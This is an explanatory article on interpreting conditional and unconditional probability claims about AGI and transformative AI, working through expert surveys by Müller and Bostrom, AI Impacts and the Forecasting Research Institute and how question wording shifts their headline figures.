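# Empirical Forecasts and Conditional Probability Claims about Transformative AI

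## What a probability about future AI says, and what it takes for granted

Researchers, company executives and panels of forecasters often express forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as probabilities. They put a percentage on a statement such as "machines will match people at nearly all mental work by 2040", or "such machines will cause a catastrophe". These events have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires. Forecasters instead combine measurement, judgement and assumptions, in proportions that differ a great deal from one forecast to the next. To use one of these percentages, a reader has to find out what event it refers to and what the forecaster assumed.

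### The events

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society rather than its capabilities, and that effect must be comparable to that of the industrial or agricultural revolution.

AGI could arrive without transformative AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), for example, allows that AGI might turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. But if every superintelligence also counts as an AGI, ASI could not arrive without AGI, so nobody can consistently give ASI by 2040 a higher probability than AGI by 2040.

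Authors define these terms differently. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, define a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, which is a much higher bar than outperforming the best individual. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits human cognition into ten abilities, weights each at 10%, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%; both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. These percentages are test scores, not probabilities of AGI. The tests leave out physical skills and specialised know-how with a market value, so even a full score would not directly predict how much work machines take over.

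Others doubt that the usual definitions of AGI refer to anything. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using a well-educated adult as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It also argues that no system with finite resources could meet a definition that requires broad generality at or above human level. If that is right, the probability of AGI under that definition is zero in every year, however much AI improves.

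In 2016, the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, put the chance of developing transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. People often take the term to mean a smaller change than the funder intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser explains that many readers associated it with talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". He means a change on the scale of the first. He charts six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the first industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death, both world wars, or the supposed second and third industrial revolutions. The change need only be more or less locked in by 2036, not complete, so people could still be arguing after that date about whether the event had happened.

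### Conditional, joint and unconditional probability

Suppose a forecaster is thinking about two statements. A is "AGI arrives by the end of 2035", and B is "spending on AI data centres keeps growing until 2030". The numbers that follow are invented.

The forecaster thinks that if spending keeps growing, AGI by 2035 has a 60% chance. This is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another holds, and the notation for it is P(A|B). She gives continued growth itself an even chance, so P(B) = 50%. And if spending does not keep growing, she still allows AGI a 10% chance, perhaps through some cheaper method: P(A|not B) = 10%. Out of a hundred imagined futures, then:

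| | AGI by 2035 | No AGI by 2035 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending keeps growing | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Spending does not keep growing | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The 30 in the top left corner is the joint probability, the probability that both things happen. Dividing it by the 50 futures in which spending grows gives back the conditional probability:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

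The unconditional probability of AGI by 2035 takes in both rows. The rule for it is the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A|B)P(B) + P(A|not B)P(not B)

P(A) = 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.35

Now suppose a newspaper reports that this forecaster sees "a 60% chance of AGI by 2035". She did give that figure, but only on the condition that growth continues, so the report overstates her overall probability by 25 percentage points. The size of the error depends on how likely she thinks continued growth is. Her overall figure would have been 55% if she had given continued growth a 90% chance, and 20% if she had given it a 20% chance.

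The 60% alone barely constrains the overall probability of AGI. If a reader knows that B has a 50% chance but has no figure for the case where B fails, the overall probability could be as low as 30% (AGI never comes without the spending) or as high as 80% (it always does). If the reader does not know P(B) either, it could be almost anywhere between 0 and 100%. A less obvious mistake is to multiply 60% by 50% and report the resulting 30% as the chance of AGI. That figure is the joint probability of the spending and AGI, so it leaves out the five futures in which AGI arrives without the spending.

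Some forecasters publish all the pieces. The forecasting team Sentinel put a 39% chance on the United States placing more than 1,000 troops on the ground in Iran before July 2026. It then gave two separate estimates for the end of hostilities: August 12, 2026 if the troops went in, and May 30, 2026 if they did not. A reader who thought 39% too high could put in another figure and keep the rest. (What one weighs is the chance of peace by a given day in each case. Averaging the two dates would not work.)

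In forecasts about AI, the condition is often in the phrase "assuming it happens", which is easy to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, includes forecasts from superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They gave a broad milestone of professional-level AI an 80% chance of happening and, assuming it happens, a median year of 2047. The chance that it happens by 2047 is then half of 80%, or 40%, rather than 50%, though this is approximate because the medians of a group do not multiply exactly.

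### A bet that is off if the condition fails

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti interpreted a probability as the fair price of a bet. Giving an event a 35% chance means regarding $35 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. A conditional probability works the same way, except that the seller refunds the money if the condition fails. Being 60% sure of something on a condition that may never hold therefore means regarding $60 as a fair price for a $100 ticket with that refund.

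The idea is older than historians had thought. In *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, Baratgin (2021) found it in a typescript from September 1928. De Finetti imagines a man who bets that a coin will show heads if he throws it, and then doesn't throw it. The man can hardly claim to have won. Lectures from 1932 use the example of a bet on a football match that is void if the teams draw. The bettor has backed the statement "if one of the two teams wins, it will be team A", which is neither true nor false if there is a draw.

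De Finetti wanted to separate this from the "if" of formal logic, where "if B then A" counts as true whenever B is false. By that logic, the man with the coin in his pocket was right. In the invented example, "if spending keeps growing, AGI arrives by 2035" is logically true in 80 of the hundred futures, since it fails only in the 20 where spending grows and AGI does not come. Treated as a called-off bet, its probability is 60%. On this second reading, if someone predicts AGI on condition of continued growth and the growth stops in 2028, the forecast is neither right nor wrong, and nobody can score it.

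The bet also gives a reason for the ratio formula. De Finetti complained in 1931 that simply stipulating the formula would make it a concealed definition. He wanted to derive it from the requirement that a person's prices not expose them to a certain loss, and Baratgin sets out the derivation de Finetti published in 1937. Suppose our forecaster charges $60 for the called-off bet on A given B and $50 for a $100 ticket on B, but will pay $40 for a $100 ticket on A and B together, when the price under the formula is $30. An opponent buys the called-off bet, buys six tenths of a ticket on B for $30, and sells her the joint ticket for $40. She then loses $10 whether or not A and B happen.

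- If spending stops growing, the opponent gets the $60 back, loses the $30 and keeps the $40.
- If spending grows and AGI comes, the opponent makes $40 on the called-off bet and $30 on B, and loses $60 on the joint ticket.
- If spending grows and AGI does not come, the opponent loses $60, makes $30 and keeps the $40.

The opponent is $10 up every time. Only a price of $30 closes the gap.

### Every probability has a background

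The philosopher Alan Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that conditional probabilities like the 60% are more basic than seemingly unconditional ones like the 35%. Easwaran notes in *Conditional Probabilities* that the ratio formula has usually been treated as the definition of conditional probability, so that P(A|B) is derived from P(A and B) and P(B). Hájek objects that people often have a definite conditional probability when those two probabilities are vague or missing. For example, I may be sure that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads if someone tosses it, but have no opinion on whether anyone will.

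Every unconditional probability depends on a conditional one. The even chance of heads, for example, depends on tacit assumptions about the coin, the toss and the surroundings, and ultimately on all the evidence the person has. Hájek cites de Finetti's view that every evaluation of probability is conditional on the evaluator's state of information. Hájek therefore treats conditional probability as basic and unconditional probability as a special case. The ratio formula still holds as a constraint whenever all its terms have definite values and P(B) is not zero.

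Mathematicians may have good reasons to reject the first half of this, leaving the background out of their formulas for whoever applies them to worry about, but the second half is enough for someone reading forecasts. The 35% is unconditional only with respect to data-centre spending. It still depends on assumptions, such as that no great war intervenes, that "AGI" will mean in 2035 what it meant to the forecaster, and that her picture of how AI improves is roughly right. Sprenger (2017), in *Conditional Degree of Belief*, argues that all probabilities in Bayesian inference, the standard method of revising beliefs in light of evidence, are relative to a model, and the model may be wrong.

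### What the "if" is doing

If every probability has conditions, it matters what sort of conditions they are. The word "if" covers at least three.

Sometimes the condition is an event that may or may not happen, like the growth in spending or the troops in Iran. A forecaster can assign such an event its own probability and can usually check later whether it happened.

Some claims about future AI rest on a premise assumed for the sake of argument. Genewein and colleagues ask the reader to assume that the trends of the past decade in computing hardware, investment and software efficiency hold for another ten years. By their estimate, "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year, so it would grow about ten-billionfold over the decade. They put no probability on the premise. They also consider a weaker one, in which investment stops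 growing, and estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work would still fall about a millionfold. Anyone who quotes the ten-billionfold figure as a prediction attributes to them a belief they did not express.

Some forecasts are conditional on what people decide to do. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, labels its dates as conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible, which is partly up to developers and governments. Hájek cites several philosophers who hold that a person making a decision need not, and perhaps cannot, assign a probability to their own choice, and that they need the probability of each outcome given each option instead. A government weighing a slowdown is in this position, but for an outsider planning a career, the government's choice is one more uncertain event. For the outsider, dates that assume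 full speed are too early to the extent that a slowdown is likely.

### Forecasts and conditional claims

An empirical forecast is a probability for a checkable event that comes mainly from measured data, or from a method or forecaster with a scored record on similar questions. A conditional claim gives a probability that depends on a premise its author has assumed or given no probability. Given Hájek's argument, the two can differ only in degree. To place a given probability between them, a reader can check whether the author stated each condition or left it implicit, whether the condition has a probability of its own, and whether any evidence bears on it.

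The June 2026 survey that produced the year 2047 also included a question about a test run by the evaluation organisation METR. The test measures the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. This forecast is close to the empirical end because METR measures the quantity and the deadline was months away. It still has tacit conditions, such as METR continuing to run the test and having enough long tasks for it, but these are mundane and anyone can look up whether they hold.

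An author might instead claim that if ASI arrives, there is a 30% chance that it ends in disaster (another invented number). The author rightly states the condition but gives it no probability, so the 30% is not an overall estimate of the chance of disaster. The 30% also depends on further conditions about the ASI's goals and who controls it, which the author may well have left unstated. Present-day systems provide some evidence about these conditions, but how far that evidence applies to a superintelligence is itself an assumption.

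## Conditions written into expert survey questions

Many of the most quoted figures about AGI and ASI come from expert surveys, whose writers often include conditions in the questions on purpose. An AI researcher may have a view on how hard the remaining technical problems are but none on the odds of a nuclear war, so it makes sense to ask her to assume there won't be one. Her answer becomes misleading if someone later quotes it without that condition.

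### Superintelligence, assuming human-level AI

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than AGI.

One question asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and to give the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had used a similar condition in 2011, when they asked a conference audience for dates "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress".

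The next question asked respondents to assume a different condition, that "such HLMI will at some point exist", and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of that point. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. Someone who thought HLMI had a 1% chance of ever existing could consistently have given the same answers.

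In their conclusion, Müller and Bostrom write that experts think superintelligence "likely to come in a few decades". The 75% does not establish that by itself, because it has no starting date. To get one, a reader has to bring in the answers about HLMI, which had an even chance of arriving by 2040. If the 75% holds whenever HLMI arrives, the chance of superintelligence by 2070 is at least

0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375

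The full figure is higher because HLMI might also arrive in 2050 and superintelligence ten years later. "Likely" could therefore be right for the sample as a whole, but only if science is not disrupted, a condition carried over from the question about dates.

The result also depends on which respondents one counts. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the list of the 100 most cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI and might be predisposed to expect it early. The conference group's medians were 2040 for an even chance of HLMI and 90% for superintelligence within thirty years of it, so the same calculation gives at least 45% by 2070. The most cited authors' medians were 2050 and 50%, which give at least 25% by 2080.

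The survey's best-known result is that experts saw about a one in three chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome for humanity. In the abstract this comes straight after the sentence on superintelligence, and reads as if it were about superintelligence. But the question was about the long-run impact of HLMI, again on the supposition that HLMI will exist. So the 31% is neither the chance of a bad outcome given superintelligence nor the overall chance of a bad outcome from AI. (Among the most cited authors it was 21%.)

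A condition like this is awkward for respondents who don't expect it to be met. About 18% ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, then faced questions about what would happen after it arrived. In de Finetti's terms, they were pricing a bet they expected to be called off, so they had little reason to price it carefully. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased.

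Müller and Bostrom's treatment of "never" answers adds a condition that was not in the question. Respondents could tick "never" instead of naming a year, and 28 did so for the 90% mark. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages, so the 2075 figure excludes the respondents, about one in six, who did not think they would ever be 90% sure.

### If science continues undisrupted

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has run a larger survey four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025), reports the October 2023 edition. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

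"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" kept the term HLMI but defined it much more strictly. Unaided machines had to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone had adopted them. The survey also kept, word for word, Müller and Bostrom's clause about scientific activity continuing without major negative disruption.

The result people quote is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 edition. Each of the 1,714 people asked this question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%, so 2047 is not the median respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.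 This time the team did count "never", entering it as 100 million years, so people who doubted that HLMI would ever come lowered the average curve.

The paper's abstract includes the condition as "if science continues undisrupted". VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* includes it in the article but not in the headline. Grace and colleagues omit it when they compare 2047 with other published forecasts, such as a median of 2031 on the forecasting site Metaculus, so a reader of that passage cannot tell whether the forecasts are based on the same assumption.

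How much does the clause matter? Nobody asked the respondents how likely a major disruption was, so any conversion needs an invented figure. Suppose the chance is 1% a year. Science then has about a 79% chance of getting from 2023 to 2047 undisturbed, and the overall chance of HLMI by 2047 is at least

0.50 × 0.79 = 0.39

The overall figure would be somewhat more than 39%, since HLMI might arrive before the disruption or despite it, and at most 50% if disruptions never speed AI up. The clause hardly matters for someone who thinks a disruption is much less likely than assumed here, but it matters a good deal for someone who expects a war over the factories that make AI chips.

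It is also unclear what counts as a major negative disruption. A nuclear war presumably would, but one respondent might also count a treaty that paused AI research for ten years, while another might consider the treaty good policy, so they would be answering different questions.

### The same 5% with and without a condition

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines about the 2023 survey all reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey's results include more than one 5% figure.

 

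AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents in one question to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, and asked about its long-run impact. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Another question, without this assumption, asked for the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was also 5%, but the mean was 16%.

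If the two questions were about the same outcome, means of 16% overall and 9% with HLMI would imply, by the law of total probability, a chance above 16% without HLMI. Weaker AI would then be more dangerous, which hardly anyone believes. The respondents probably paid little attention to the condition and were reacting to other differences between the questions, such as having to divide 100% among five outcomes in only one of them.

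AI Impacts also repeated Müller and Bostrom's question about what follows HLMI. The question assumed that HLMI exists, and the median of 282 answers was a 10% chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. The 60% is between the 50% from the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey and the 75% from their whole sample. This is consistent with Walsh's suspicion about the sample, although the definitions had changed between the surveys.

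### The 85% who did not answer

A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who were not worried about AI had ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in *FAQ* (2025) that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so few people quit when they saw the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. Grace also cites an analysis of 199 surveys that would predict a response rate of about 10% for a mailing list this long.

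These are good answers to the charge that worried people produced the 5%, but they are less relevant to the 2047 date. Grace and colleagues provide more useful evidence on the date by comparing random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, so a fuller sample might have given a slightly earlier date. But the comparison covers only traits that the team could look up, which do not include opinions. Grace concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. Müller and Bostrom had pressed 28 non-respondents by personal email and got three more answers,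 too few to draw conclusions from.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Grace said in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not posted any on its blog by January 2026. The 2047 figure therefore reflects what researchers thought in autumn 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

### AGI before 2100, and if so when

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of the same name (LEAP), which puts new questions to the same people every month. The institute picked 339 experts of the kind policymakers would consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament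 run by a US intelligence research agency. In the first three rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and panelists gave written reasons for their answers.

For most quantities, LEAP asks each person for the three values that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. This lets the institute separate how unsure each expert is from how much the experts disagree. Across the first three rounds, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variation.

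The eighth round, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, included a two-part question about AGI. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

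The median expert gave 80% for the first part. For the second, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The institute's heading in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reads "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The paragraph below it states the condition, but anyone who reads only the heading will think experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050.

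Unlike the clause about undisrupted science, this condition has a probability of its own, so the conversion needs no invented figure. Each conditional probability is multiplied by 80%:

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

There is no second term to add, because if the panel never agrees before 2100, it has not agreed by 2050 either. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057 or 2058 if the probability rises evenly in between. Removing the condition moves the date for a 75% chance much further, from 2065 to some later year before 2100 that can't be determined from the answers.

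All this treats the medians of a group as if they were the answers of one person, and that can go wrong. Take three invented forecasters, A, B and C, who give 90%, 80% and 40% for AGI before 2100. Their chances for 2050, if it happens, are 80%, 50% and 20%, but these can be matched to the three people in different ways:

| | Before 2100 | By 2050 if it happens, first matching | Overall by 2050 | By 2050 if it happens, second matching | Overall by 2050 |
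| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 80% | 72% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% | 80% | 64% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 45% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% under both matchings, but the median forecaster's overall chance is 20% under one and 45% under the other. The error is probably smaller with hundreds of panelists than in this example, though measuring it requires the individual answers. The institute has them and could multiply each person's two answers before taking the median.

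The event is also defined by a majority of a panel agreeing that AGI has arrived, which could happen years after the arrival or, if panelists are easily impressed, before it. The institute has had trouble with this sort of wording before. It had reported a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, but after criticism recorded in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), it changed this to a forecast that 23% of panelists would say such progress had happened.

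Once the 80% is counted, LEAP's 2050 becomes a date about ten years later than AI Impacts' 2047. One would expect an earlier date from LEAP, because its milestone leaves out physical work and allows a machine to cost five times as much as a person, which should make it easier to reach. The LEAP experts may have expected slower progress than the conference authors did. Some of the gap could also come from the wait for a panel to agree, and some from the clause about undisrupted science, which LEAP's question did not include.

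## How the form of a question changes the answer

Experts on two panels may give different dates because they hold different views, or because they answered different questions. AI Impacts can partly separate these causes because it asks randomly chosen groups within one sample different versions of a question. The groups should have similar opinions, so a large gap between their answers has to come from the questions.

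### Every task and every occupation

The 2047 date came from respondents who estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another 774 respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the survey team calls "full automation of labor". Grace and colleagues give these pooled forecasts:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
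| --- | --- | --- |
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks. It could also count as one complicated task, and Grace originally meant "task" that broadly, according to *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Either way, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so in any given year the probability that machines can do every occupation should be at least as high as the probability that they can do every task. Yet the respondents' forecast for occupations was 69 years later than their forecast for tasks. The gap was also more than sixty years in both the 2016 and 2022 editions of the survey.

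Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the answers for tasks and occupations differ. Only the question about tasks included the clause about science continuing undisrupted, but that can't explain much of the gap. Even with the invented 1% yearly chance of disruption used earlier, the chance for tasks by 2047 is at least 39%, whereas the pooled chance for occupations in Adamczewski's table reaches only 20% by 2051.

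The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about surgery in detail may be less willing to accept that machines will do everything. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggest that "occupation" brings physical work to mind in a way that "task" does not. But the largest group of jobs named as among the last (91 answers) fell under computing and mathematics, which is weak evidence against that suggestion.

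The team also made a third, indirect estimate by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it, then projecting that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for tasks than to the 93 for occupations. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because each projection covers a single area, and one area can reach human level long before the last one does.

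Readers mostly see only one of the dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the preprint and found seven that gave a date for either milestone, of which six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. He therefore prefers to pool the two sets of answers, which with his other choices of method gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling takes the 2116 date into account, but it also averages two answers that can't both be right.

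### A year or a probability

The survey team varied something else as well. Half the respondents named the number of years until the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. Anyone with a settled view should be able to answer either way and describe the same curve. These are some of the median answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting:

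| | Every task | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

When the question was about tasks, people asked to name a year gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while people asked to name a probability gave a 50% chance within 40. After fitting and averaging the curves, Grace and colleagues get 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second, or 2040 and 2057. The 2047 date in the headlines comes from giving the two groups equal weight.

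The same thing happened in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) calls the two forms logically equivalent but reports that respondents did not treat them that way on any of the forecasting questions. The researchers averaged the results from the two forms, and the later surveys did the same. This average is a convention, since nobody knows which form is more accurate.

A plausible reason for the gap is that each form of the question sets either the probability or the year and asks for the other. Someone asked for the year when the chance reaches 90% must name one or take the drastic step of writing "never". Someone asked for the chance "within 10 years" can enter 0%, and at least 15% of those answering about tasks did.

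The form of the question affects comparisons over time less than it affects the dates themselves. The team used the same mix of forms in 2022 and 2023, and even the half of the 2023 sample with the later forecast expected machines to master every task in 34 years, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample. So researchers' expectations did move earlier that year, regardless of how reliable the 2047 date is.

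### A percentage or odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger gap in 2022, while running a tournament on existential risk. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median domain expert in the tournament gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. According to Williams and the institute, a survey run alongside the tournament questioned college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States.

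*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the original study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports that the graduates' median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some other unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is smaller by a factor of about 750,000.

One of the examples was a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The end of humanity is 15,000 times more likely than that according to the first median, and fifty times less likely according to the second. It is hard to believe that both answers express a stable opinion the graduates held.

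Other research has found more ordinary effects of format. People generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that people gave fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% when they marked a visual scale than when they typed into an empty box. The institute changed both the format and the examples, so its comparison can't show which caused the difference. The examples seem the more likely cause, though this is only a guess, because they showed a scale of very small numbers to people who might otherwise have gone no lower than 1%.

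There is some reason to distrust the higher answer. According to *Recalibrating Probabilistic Forecasts to Improve Their Accuracy*, people tend to overestimate rare events and to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and averaging many answers does not remove the tendency. If the true chance is almost zero, a careless answer can be far off only by being too high. The lower answer may also be biased, because a list of freak accidents can suggest that extinction is similarly unlikely, which is the point in dispute.

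The result bears on the 5% figure from the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, who also typed in percentages. Grace doubts that they meant something far smaller. Someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and they would have to be confused too. People who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more chance to encounter other small risks, gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Grace adds that she knows of only one instance of the effect.

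This accounts well for rounding, but less well for the possibility that respondents use "5%" to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about", without calculating anything. AI Impacts could test for this by giving a random part of its next sample the "1 in X" version of the question.

### The "23% chance" of rapid progress

In those cases, people answered the question as written, and its wording affected their answers. But the institute described one of LEAP's best-known figures as the answer to a different question from the one it had asked.

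In LEAP's first round, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The question was three and a half pages long, including the scenarios. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario.

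The institute's report restated this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. But a share of votes is not a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win the election. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and the pseudonymous writer titotal raised it with the institute and later published an account.

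titotal explains the difference by way of an intermediate question, the chance that the panel as a body will pick "rapid". Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it. If it doesn't, the panel still has a 20% chance of calling progress rapid. By the law of total probability, her chance that the panel picks "rapid" is

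0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 0.36

She would answer 36% while believing 23%. Her answer would still be higher than her belief, at 28%, if the panel had no bias towards "rapid" and erred 10% of the time in either direction.

The institute asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid", so the expert's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the 90% and 20% are now the shares who would choose it in each case. If the institute penalises the square of her error, as titotal reports that it does, she should give the probability-weighted average, 36%, even though she expects the share to be either 90% or 20%. If it penalised the absolute error, she should give 20%, the share in the likelier case.

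The sum can also be run backwards. If the experts had answered exactly as worded, with those same expectations of the panel, an answer of 23% would imply a chance of rapid progress of only

(0.23 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 0.04

With the panel that errs 10% of the time either way, the published figure would imply about 16%. The figure could reflect quite different beliefs, depending on what the experts thought of their fellow panelists. The institute did not ask them about this.

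Ezra Karger and Connacher Murphy of the institute defended the question, saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes. Researchers have also worked on rewarding forecasters for predicting other people's answers. Karger added that a stubborn panelist might call progress rapid whatever happened, so it is useful to have him forecast his peers' votes instead. titotal replies that a single question can't separate a panelist's view of progress from his view of how the others will vote. A panelist who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not, or that the others will choose at random.

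Karger also objected that the error had little effect on a long report with five main findings, each resting on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the error does not undermine the rest of the report, but pointed out that only a few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that readers were likely to single out this question.

The institute's corrected wording, which presents the 23% as a share of the panel, describes the question accurately, but some of the panelists behind that figure may have answered with probabilities. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread the question, and if the institute's own staff could confuse the versions, other panelists probably did too. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) was still repeating the old version, "only a 23% chance", in December.

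titotal recommends asking directly for the chance of each scenario, and adding questions about the panel for the sake of scoring. The AGI question in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* did ask for a probability, though still that of a verdict by the panel.

### Asking more carefully

Researchers in other fields have spent decades on procedures for getting better judgements from experts. Three are widely used, and they address different sources of error.

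The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A coordinator sends experts a questionnaire, which they answer separately and anonymously. The coordinator then returns a summary of the answers, often with the reasons people gave for unusual ones, and everyone may revise their answers. This repeats until the answers stop changing. Anonymity is meant to keep the most senior or talkative person from deciding the result.

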